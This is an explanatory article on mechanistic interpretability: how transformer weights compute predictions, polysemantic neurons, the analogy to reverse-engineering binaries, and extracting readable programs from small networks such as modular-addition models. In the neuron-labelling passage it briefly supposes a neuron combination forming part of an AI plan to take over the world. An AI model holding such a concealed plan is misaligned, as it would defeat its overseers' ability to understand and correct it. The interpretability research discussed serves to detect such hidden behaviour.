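# Reading neural network weights: progress against AI capability, and the prospect of readable source code

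## What is inside a trained neural network?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a long list of numbers, called weights. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude have billions of weights, and some models have trillions. Engineers write the fairly short code that multiplies and adds these numbers, but a training procedure sets their values. People usually can't tell what a weight is for by looking at it.

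Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network computes its outputs, by analyzing its weights and the intermediate numbers it computes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to working backwards from a compiled program, the machine instructions that a computer runs, to readable source code. Unlike a compiled program, however, a network was never written as source code, so there may be none to recover.

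Training starts from random weights. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A formula called the loss then gives a penalty, which is larger when the network gave the actual next token a lower probability. The training program uses calculus to work out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the penalty, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over an enormous body of text and ends with a file of numbers, without recording why any weight has the value it has. Later rounds of training, which turn the predictor into an assistant, use scores other than next-token prediction, but they also only make small changes to the weights.

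### From a token to a prediction

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, which process text token by token through a stack of similar layers. A likely next token in the unfinished sentence "She waited for a" is "while".

The program first looks up each token in a table called the embedding, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The residual stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because layers can only add to it, whatever one layer puts there stays until another layer adds the negative.

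Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a share for that token and every earlier one, with the shares summing to one. It then adds to the token's stream a blend of information from those tokens, weighted by their shares. In the example, the stream at "a" initially has no information about the words before it. After some attention layers, it can carry the information that "waited for" came earlier.

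An MLP layer (short for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers call it a feed-forward layer) follows each attention layer. It works on each token's stream separately and consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has entries. The two kinds of layer alternate to the top of the stack. A final table, the unembedding, then turns the stream at the last token into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

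Because each layer only adds to what it receives, the final scores are a sum of contributions from the embedding, the heads and the neurons, apart from a rescaling step that most models apply along the way. The embedding's contribution can reflect only what the current token alone implies about the next one. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack". The contributions are not independent, though, because what a neuron in a later layer adds depends on everything the earlier layers have added.

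### One neuron by hand

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as a unit that takes inputs from several other units and outputs a single number. In a transformer's MLP layer, each neuron also has a fixed vector, which this number scales.

Suppose that the residual stream has only three entries and that at the token "a" it holds x = (2, 1, 0). The neuron has three input weights, k = (1, −1, 3), an offset (the bias) of −0.5, and three output weights, v = (0, 4, −2). Multiply the stream by the input weights entry by entry, add up, and add the bias:

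2·1 + 1·(−1) + 0·3 − 0.5 = 0.5

A nonlinear function comes next. The simplest in common use, ReLU, keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. Here it leaves 0.5, which is the neuron's activation on this input. The neuron then adds 0.5 times v, or (0, 2, −1), to the stream. Other inputs give other activations:

| Stream x | Sum before ReLU | Activation | Added to the stream |
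|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 2, −1) |
| (2, 1, 1) | 3.5 | 3.5 | (0, 14, −7) |
| (1, 2, 0) | −1.5 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

The output vector's direction is fixed, but its size varies with the input and is zero for many inputs. This cut-off at zero lets the network treat one case differently from another. Without it, the whole layer would be equivalent to a single round of multiplying and adding.

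If this neuron is in the last layer, we can easily calculate its effect on the prediction. Suppose the unembedding has the vector (0, 1, −1) for "while" and (1, 0, 1) for "banana". Adding (0, 2, −1) raises the score of "while" by 3 and lowers that of "banana" by 1. Each word's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, so the odds of "while" against "banana" increase by a factor of e⁴, about 55.

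In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed reading every MLP neuron as a key-value pair. The neuron's input weights are a "key" that matches some pattern in the text, and its output weights are a "value" that favours certain next tokens. By their count, MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights.

Many current models use a gated version of the neuron. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) set out several such designs, including SwiGLU, which *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) reports is used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. A SwiGLU neuron has two input vectors, g and u, and its activation is Swish(x·g) × (x·u), where Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. With the same x = (2, 1, 0), the earlier k as g, u = (−1, 0, 1) and no bias, x·g is 1, Swish(1)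 is about 0.73 and x·u is −2, so the activation is about −1.46. The neuron therefore adds a negative multiple of its output vector, which pushes "while" down. A ReLU neuron cannot do that, since its activation is never negative. A gated neuron can do one job when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, so some researchers count each sign separately, as a neuron pole.

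### Weights, activations and interventions

People who say they have looked inside a model may have read its weights, recorded its activations on chosen inputs, or changed something and observed the result. These are different kinds of evidence, and treating one as another causes much confusion.

Reading the weights needs no input text. In the worked example, the file shows that the neuron multiplies the third entry of the stream by 3, but not what that entry stands for. In a real transformer, the entry need not stand for anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would change all those numbers but leave the model's behavior exactly the same. A weight is therefore informative only once someone knows what the values it connects represent.

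Recording activations means running the model on many texts and noting when a neuron fires. Geva and colleagues did this for 160 neurons, ten from each layer of a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text. They computed each neuron's activation on the first word of every training sentence, then the first two words, and so on up to the full sentence. For each neuron, they kept the 25 texts that activated it most and asked graduate students in language processing what those texts had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. A neuron in the first layer fired on text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer fired on passages about television shows.

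That is encouraging, but the standard for a pattern was low. A pattern counted if it appeared in three of the 25 texts, and one student judged each neuron. The average neuron also had 3.6 patterns rather than one. The top 25 texts are a tiny and unusual sample of a neuron's activity. In the same model, a typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, so most of the time a neuron is active on text that nobody in the study examined.

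Interventions test cause and effect. The most common is ablation, which means switching off part of the network to see what changes. Setting the activation of the neuron in the worked example to zero removes the three points it had added to "while". If the model still predicts "while", the neuron was not needed for that text, though it may still have contributed. If the model's predictions get much worse, the neuron mattered on the texts tested, but this does not show what it computes or what it would do on other texts.

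Anyone who has a network's file can print every weight and log every activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The numbers are hard to interpret because they are unlabeled, there are so many of them, and they act together. The small model in Geva and colleagues' study has 65,536 neurons with 1,024 input and 1,024 output weights each, or about 134 million numbers in its MLP layers alone. Understanding each neuron separately would not have been enough either. In at least about 68% of the texts they examined, the token that a layer's summed output ranked first was not the top-ranked token for any single neuron in that layer. Three years later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a transformer with one attention layer and one plain MLP layer of 512 neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), they still described such a model as, in a sense, the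 simplest language model that they profoundly did not understand.

### Features, circuits and the cat-and-car neuron

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from work on images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) reported on thousands of hours spent studying single neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Other researchers had long studied individual neurons, and many doubted that the neurons' apparent meanings were real. *Zoom In* proposed that researchers could go further and find algorithms in the individual weights.

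They used "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. They took features to be directions in a layer's activations, meaning particular weighted combinations of neurons. A single neuron is the simplest such direction.

A circuit is a set of parts and the connections between them that together carry out one identifiable computation. The researchers' best-documented case is a family of neurons that detect curves, each at its own angle. The weights leading into one of these neurons from an earlier, cruder curve detector form a five-by-five grid, in which the positive weights trace out a curve. The weights from earlier detectors for the opposite orientation are negative. The researchers used their explanation to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This is a stricter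 test than collecting examples, since a wrong explanation would probably have failed it. They said they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. They had seen curve detectors in several networks, but called their evidence that the same circuits recur across networks anecdotal.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. The standard example, which *Zoom In* labels 4e:55, fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the essay, has since reinterpreted it as a detector of pointed shapes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can examine individually. Language models have such neurons too.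 Bricken and colleagues describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

According to the superposition hypothesis, such neurons arise because a network stores more features than it has neurons. It does this by letting unrelated features overlap, which does little harm as long as they rarely occur together. Olah and colleagues proposed the hypothesis after finding a neuron that detected cars and little else, and seeing that the next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs.

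Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, however. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got neurons with several meanings. They explain this with a toy model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that token correctly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. A neuron like 4e:55 is therefore not proof of superposition, and a network without superposition could still be full of polysemantic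 neurons.

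## What would count as readable source code for a trained network?

Programmers write source code with names and comments that help other people follow it. A compiler usually discards both when it turns the code into a binary, the compiled program. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, likened a network's weights to the instructions in a binary. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, took the comparison further and matched up the parts:

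| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor that runs it | Architecture |
| Memory while it runs | Activations |
| Variable, or its place in memory | Neuron or feature direction |

Most of the difficulty is in the last row. Olah's example is the statement y = x + 5, which means nothing until the reader knows what x and y are. A weight is a similar statement about how one activation affects a later one. To work out what a binary does without its source code, reverse engineers have to decide which stretches of memory form a single variable and what each variable stands for. Interpretability researchers have to do the same with vectors of thousands of activations.

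The neuron worked out by hand earlier looks like this in Python:

```
a = max(0, x[0] - x[1] + 3*x[2] - 0.5)
x[1] += 4*a
x[2] -= 2*a
```

Suppose researchers discover that it responds to text about waiting. Because it is in the last layer, they can rewrite it in terms of its effect on the two words in the example:

```
waiting = max(0, x[0] - x[1] + 3*x[2] - 0.5)
score["while"] += 6*waiting
score["banana"] -= 2*waiting
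```

That is much better, but the first line still contains three unnamed variables, and their names have to come from work on earlier layers.

Ordinary memory is fairly easy to divide up because, as Olah points out, most bytes hold one thing. Programmers arrange it this way partly because it is easier to think about and partly because hardware handles it efficiently. He suggests that functions like ReLU, which act on one neuron at a time, similarly encourage a network to line its features up with its neurons. His main reason for doubting this was polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split activations into features. Nick Cammarata would change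 the table itself. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he describes neurons less as nouns and more as control flow, the part of a program that decides which other parts run.

### A program that nobody wrote

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Tesla, used a different version of the analogy in his 2017 essay "Software 2.0". In Software 1.0, a programmer writes explicit instructions. According to Full Stack Deep Learning's lecture notes, *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), in Software 2.0 an automatic search finds a program written in a much less human-friendly language, such as the weights of a network. People label data and maintain the surrounding tools. Crosley quotes Karpathy as writing that training "compiles the dataset into the binary".

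On this view, a network's source code is its training data. Engineers can change the network by changing the data and training again, but the data is little help in reading the result. Someone who had read every training example would still not know which patterns the network had learned or how it computes them. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights may also respond differently to a new input, whereas binaries that different compilers produce from the same source should behave alike.

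A binary looks as meaningless as a file of weights, but people assume it has a readable version because they know somebody wrote one. *Reading Made-Up Minds*, by osteele, therefore calls the difference historical rather than mathematical. The history still affects what we should expect, because a programmer has to understand a program well enough to write it, while training doesn't require anyone to understand the resulting network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the assumption that people can understand the general algorithms networks learn the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism". They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. They also accept that networks may have memorised some answers or may rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

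In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released the weights of a network as a puzzle, asking which input would make the output positive. chrislernunes (2026) suspected that somebody had built the network by hand, partly because its weights were whole numbers. With a hand-built network, a solver can look for the designer's intentions, as reverse engineers do with binaries. A trained network has no designer in that sense, but it may still contain a simple program. Neuroexplicit's *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes how researchers extracted readable programs from some small transformers.

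The lack of original source code may matter less than it seems, because reverse engineers don't recover the original either. When they reconstruct source code, they write a new program that does the same job. Compilers rearrange code to make it faster, which can scatter one source line across several places in the binary or merge several lines into one instruction. *Reimagining Disassembly Interfaces with Visualization* (Hye, LeGendre and Isaacs, 2025) describes how this makes a binary hard to follow even for developers who have the source beside it.

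### Six tests

Researchers have no agreed standard for what counts as readable source code for a trained network. Six tests cover most of what programmers want from source code: it should be faithful to the network, complete, short enough to read, made of parts that a person can understand separately, runnable in place of the network, and editable with predictable effects.

A source-like description of a network must match its intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time. The formula 100 × 101 ÷ 2 gives the same answer, but it doesn't describe how the program works and can't predict what happens if someone stops it halfway. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness. They use explanatory faithfulness for the stronger standard, which also requires the intermediate steps to match, and measure it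 by how closely the values in the explanation follow the network's activations, layer by layer, over some set of inputs. Explanatory faithfulness is hard to establish. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) recount a case in which two teams produced apparently valid but contradictory explanations of the same model.

A complete description leaves out nothing that affects the output. Philosophers of science call an account that omits some of the structure a "mechanism sketch", a term that *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) applies to explanations of neural networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out a test for completeness. Researchers keep the variables that the explanation covers at their original values, replace all the others with values drawn from a baseline distribution (for example, values recorded on other texts), and check whether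 the behaviour persists. If it does, the explanation covered what mattered on the inputs they tried, but a part that matters on only one text in a million will look irrelevant in almost any sample. Voss and colleagues, who generally looked at only the largest weights, said they did not know how much the rest mattered.

Readable source code has to be both short and clear, and a description can be one without the other. *Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits it takes to write down, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. A zip file does well on the second measure, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that it gives anyone a better understanding of the original file. The parts of a zip file mean nothing separately, and Olah thinks that separable parts are what make a program understandable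 at all. He writes that a program written as one giant function might be difficult to follow, but the idea of a program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables terrifies him.

A runnable description is precise enough to replace the network, or one part of it. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, suggests testing a written explanation of when a feature is active by predicting the feature's activations from the explanation alone, putting those predictions into the model in place of the real values, and checking whether the model gets worse. The author is optimistic about fully understanding networks but concedes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest measures researchers can devise.

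Programmers also expect to change a line and know what else will change. Goodfire, an interpretability startup, reports that it edited the behaviour of a language model with 67 million weights without further training. That is encouraging, but predicting all the side effects of an edit is harder than getting the desired change.

### Five hard cases

Here is how five imaginary descriptions of a large language model do on these tests:

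| Description | Faithful | Complete | Short enough | Separable parts | Runnable | Editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All its matrix arithmetic, printed as Python | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| A lookup table of every input and output | Outputs only | Outputs only | No | Yes, row by row | In principle | One answer at a time |
| A labelled list of every neuron | If the labels are right | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Partly |
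| A one-page English summary | Too vague to test | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An exact, well-organised program of ten million lines | Yes | Yes | Not for one reader | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The printed arithmetic fails as readable source code because it is the weights in another format. A programmer could shorten it to a few pages by moving the numbers to a separate file and looping over the layers. But engineers already have that code, and the numbers would still be part of the program. The individual numbers also may not mean anything, because of the rotation that Elhage and colleagues described.

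Anyone can read a row of the lookup table, and changing a row changes only one answer. But the table has no intermediate steps, so nobody can use it to predict what happens when a neuron is switched off. It is also impossibly long, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens. Olah argues that programmers can understand software despite its huge number of possible inputs because code is a much shorter description than a list of cases. He hopes that the weights, which are also a finite description, will let people understand networks in the same way.

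The list of neurons would have 307,200 entries for GPT-2 XL, an early language model, according to Hindustan Times. People could search such a list, but even with perfect labels it would be like having a program's variable names without the statements that use them. The list omits the attention heads and all the connections, and a label such as "pointed shapes" doesn't give the number that a later layer uses. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that labels can guarantee a complete account, since a neuron may do something else in combination with others. In the newspaper's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

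A one-page summary has to leave out nearly everything a large model has learned. "It uses the context to predict the next word" is true of every language model, so no one can use it to predict how two of them will differ.

The ten-million-line program fails only because it is too long. At 200 lines an hour and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need 25 years to read it, and a team of 100 would need three months. Nobody knows how long such a program would be for a large model. Olah points out that compiled operating systems are also very large and that people can often understand them eventually. A reply to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* is more pessimistic, arguing that no person can hold all the detail that an AI system takes in from the world. It also argues that reading only the relevant part isn't enough, because a full answer to any question requires showing that no hidden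 structure elsewhere invalidates it.

That objection is much weaker if the parts are separable. When a function can affect the rest of a program only through the value it returns, a reader who has checked that value can ignore how the function computes it. Ten million lines of code divided this way could therefore be easier to read than one million lines that aren't.

### How people read binaries

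Professional reverse engineers rarely try to read a whole program. *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* contains Nanda's notes from a call with Itay Yona, an expert reverse engineer. Turning a binary into assembly, a written form of the processor's instructions, is easy, but understanding the assembly is hard. The files can be hundreds of megabytes, and Yona considers reverse engineering a whole file a massive waste of time. Instead, he runs the program on many inputs, guesses how a programmer would have written it, and looks for the function that matters.

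One of his examples is finding where Photoshop checks a serial number. A wrong number brings up an error window, so he would use a debugger to pause the program whenever it opens a window. He could then trace which functions led to the error window. Nanda had assumed the goal was to recover the full source code and was surprised to learn that it rarely is.

This approach only partly carries over to neural networks. A program typically runs a small part of its code at a time, so knowing which part is running narrows the search. A standard transformer uses nearly all its weights to process every token. Reverse engineers also tend to know how a program stores its input, such as an image with a height and a width, but working out how a network represents its input is a large part of the job.

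In a passage that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most, because each neuron they explain limits the plausible explanations of the neurons around it. The right approach also depends on the question. Someone looking for a serial-number check can stop after finding it, but someone who wants to rule out hidden behaviour has to account for the rest of the program.

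## Has any trained network been turned into a readable program?

Yes, but this has been done only for small networks that do one precisely defined task. The best-understood case is modular addition, which gives the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p, called the modulus. Hours on a clock work this way with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, then worked out by hand how it did so. The network had 128 entries in its residual stream, four attention heads and 512 neurons, for a total of about 227,000 weights. It read "a b =" and gave each of the 113 possible answers a score. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

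### Addition on a circle

The network places the numbers from 0 to p − 1 around a circle and adds a and b by adding their angles. It does this at several frequencies. A frequency is a whole number k, and it sets the angle between neighbouring numbers, w = 2πk/p. The steps are:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
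3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The network adds up the results for all its frequencies, so the score of c is the sum over k of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest possible value at every frequency.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. At k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. Their cosines are −0.90 and −0.22, and their sines are 0.43 and −0.97. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62 and a sine of (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78. Those belong to an angle of 51.4°, which is where the number 1 is, and 3 + 5 = 8 does leave a remainder of 1. The candidates score as follows:

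| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

One frequency would be enough to identify the right answer, but only by a small margin. With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and the numbers on either side of it would score 0.998. Adding more frequencies widens the margin, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another.

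Nanda and colleagues found the first evidence for this account in the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a significant size, and later parts of the network made substantial use of five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The weights leading from the neurons to the answer scores consisted almost entirely of sine and cosine waves at the same five frequencies. These waves correspond to ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The functions sin(w(a+b)) and cos(w(a+b)) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation along these directions.

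The researchers then removed the ten directions, which raised the loss from about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73). Keeping only the ten directions halved the original loss. They also fitted a short formula, with sines and cosines of a single frequency, to each neuron. The formula worked well for 433 of the 512 neurons, and replacing those neurons' activations with its values did not change accuracy.

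This is unusually strong evidence, partly because the task has so few inputs that a researcher can run all of them. But the description isn't exact. The formula in step 4 accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores, and 79 neurons have no good formula. Replacing the network's own scores with the formula's lowers the loss, which suggests the unexplained part is mostly noise, but an exact description would include that noise.

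The network memorised the training pairs before it learned this algorithm, and it did badly on all other pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for, they could see the circular algorithm forming after about 1,400 passes, long before the test results improved. Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, then removed the memorised answers. Networks trained without weight decay or something similar never switched to the algorithm. A network with the same architecture and training data may therefore contain either a short program or a memorised table, and nobody could tell which from its accuracy on the training pairs.

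### The same task, another algorithm

Nanda and colleagues got broadly the same results with other depths, moduli and amounts of training data. But Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can learn more than one solution to modular addition.

Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers with p = 59, a standard one and one whose attention they fixed so that every token always received the same share. Both networks learned the task and placed the numbers on circles. The standard one used the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. The one with fixed attention used a different one, which they call the Pizza.

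The Clock has to multiply a value from a by a value from b, and attention is good at that. Without it, the network has only addition and ReLU, and the Pizza needs nothing else. In the terms of *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the Clock adds two angles and the Pizza adds two vectors. Here is a simple version for one frequency:

```
x = (cos(w*a) + cos(w*b)) / 2
y = (sin(w*a) + sin(w*b)) / 2
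u = abs(x) - abs(y)
v = (abs(x + y) - abs(x - y)) / sqrt(2)
score[c] = u*cos(w*c) + v*sin(w*c)
```

The first two lines find the midpoint of a and b. Its angle from the centre is the average of the angles of a and b, or exactly opposite that average, so doubling the midpoint's angle gives the sum of the two. The next two lines approximate this doubling using absolute values, which neurons can easily compute because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The last line compares the result with every candidate, as the Clock does. Zhong and colleagues found a more complicated version of the middle lines in the trained network.

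With p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the halfway point is (−0.56, −0.27), at an angle of 205.7°. The doubling step gives (0.29, 0.38), at 52.7°, close to the exact 51.4°. Candidate 1 scores highest at 0.48, followed by candidate 2 at 0.31 and candidate 0 at 0.29.

The Pizza is weak when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because the point halfway between them is then near the centre and its direction gives only a weak signal. The Pizza's score is approximately |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. With p = 7 and k = 1, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all have the answer 1, but their factors are 1, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively.

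Zhong and colleagues used that factor to tell the algorithms apart. The score of the right answer depended on a − b in the network with fixed attention but not in the standard network. They also cut the fixed-attention network down to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. With one circle, the network got only 32.8% of sums right. It needed the other circles, at other frequencies, to cover the pairs where the first one fails.

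Next they trained many networks with attention strengths between the two extremes. Weak attention led to the Pizza and strong attention to the Clock. The switch was fairly sharp and came at a higher attention strength in wider networks. Some networks seemed to use both. This account is incomplete, because only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. The cutoff for circularity was strict, so some of the others may have been nearly circular. But some arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of those for later.

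Later work has generalized these findings. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis from modular addition to other group operations, such as combining permutations. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same use of periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several different numbers. Each frequency in the network roughly narrows down the answer, and only the right answer fits all the frequencies. If so, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm, and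 whether they count as the same program depends on how much detail the description has to include.

### Compiling programs into transformers

Nanda and colleagues said that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models would need automated methods. Researchers have since tried to automate the step from weights to program. Some compiled a known program into a network and tried to recover it, some designed a network that would be easy to convert, and some worked on networks trained in the usual way. Only the results on ordinary networks give much evidence about whether a language model could be decompiled, but the other two approaches show how well extraction works when conditions are good.

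Much of this work uses RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. Its operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. A "select" operation compares positions in the text and marks which ones each position should read from, and an "aggregate" operation averages the values at the marked positions. Together they correspond to an attention head. Element-wise operations correspond to an MLP layer, since they work on each position separately. To find what share of the letters so far are "a", a RASP program could assign 1 to every "a" and 0 to every other letter, select all positions so far, and aggregate. For "b a a b", the result at the last letter is 0.5.

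*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns human-readable programs into transformer weights. Researchers already have the source code for these transformers, so they can use them to check whether an interpretability method finds the right answer. The compiled networks are less efficient and less realistic than trained ones, and *Tracr* predicts that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way.

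In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) used Tracr to compile a large set of programs into transformer weights, then trained another network to recover each program from its weights. The network reproduced the original program exactly in more than 30% of the test cases, and in more than 70% it wrote a program that did the same thing as the original.

The decompiler's result is good for an early attempt, but the task was like decompiling a binary when you know which compiler produced it. Tracr had compiled every network in the test set from a short program and laid it out in a regular way. A trained network offers neither advantage, and even with both, the decompiler produced a wrong program in up to 30% of cases.

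### From recurrent networks to Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) starts with networks that learned their tasks from data. Its method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a vector of numbers, called the state, from each item to the next.

One of the tasks is parity: reading a string of bits and reporting whether the number of ones so far is odd. A network that does this needs to remember only one fact, so its state vector might stay close to one point after an even number of ones and close to another after an odd number. MIPS first uses an autoencoder to relabel such points with whole numbers, here 0 and 1. The network has then become a finite state machine, a table giving the next state for each combination of current state and input. With four combinations, the table is short: the state changes if the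 bit is 1 and stays the same otherwise. Finally, MIPS searches for a formula that fits the table and writes it as Python:

```
state = 0
for bit in bits:
    state = state ^ bit
```

The symbol ^ is Python's "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks that a recurrent network can learn. The language model GPT-4 solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the comparison matters less than it did. MIPS is still unusual in producing programs without drawing on any human-written code.

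### A transformer built to be read

Recurrent networks are a relatively easy target if their state can be reduced to a few whole numbers. In a transformer, many features may overlap in the same vector. One response is to change the transformer. Friedman, Wettig and Chen did this in 2023 with Transformer Programs, whose attention and variables are so restricted that anyone can convert the trained network into code mechanically. (Training a network with nearly all its weights at zero is another way to make it easier to read.)

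*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) built on that design. In its Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a growing list of separate numbers. Each part of the network appends its output as a new variable instead of adding it to existing ones. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another. The MLP consists of small units that usually take two numbers from the list and return one.

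Training relies on small adjustments, so all-or-nothing choices like "copy from the previous position" are hard to train. The researchers therefore let each part begin with a blend of all its options. During training they gradually lower a setting called the temperature from 10 to 0.1, until each blend becomes a single choice.

They then extract the program in three stages. First, they test whether each attention head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. Next, they record the inputs and outputs of each small MLP unit and search for a formula that fits them (symbolic regression). Finally, they start from the output and replace each variable with its formula until only the original inputs remain. The process takes between a few minutes and several tens of minutes per network.

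The networks were tiny, with one or two layers and two or three heads per layer, an equal number of MLP units, and input sequences of ten numbers. According to the accuracy figures Zhang and colleagues report, the extracted programs were perfect on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, while MIPS was perfect on 21. The Discrete Transformer did worst on a task about motion in a magnetic field (2% accuracy) and on division by three (67%). It did well on five tasks that MIPS cannot handle because they involve continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. These rates would be lower if the researchers had not left out tasks whose rule their formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes.

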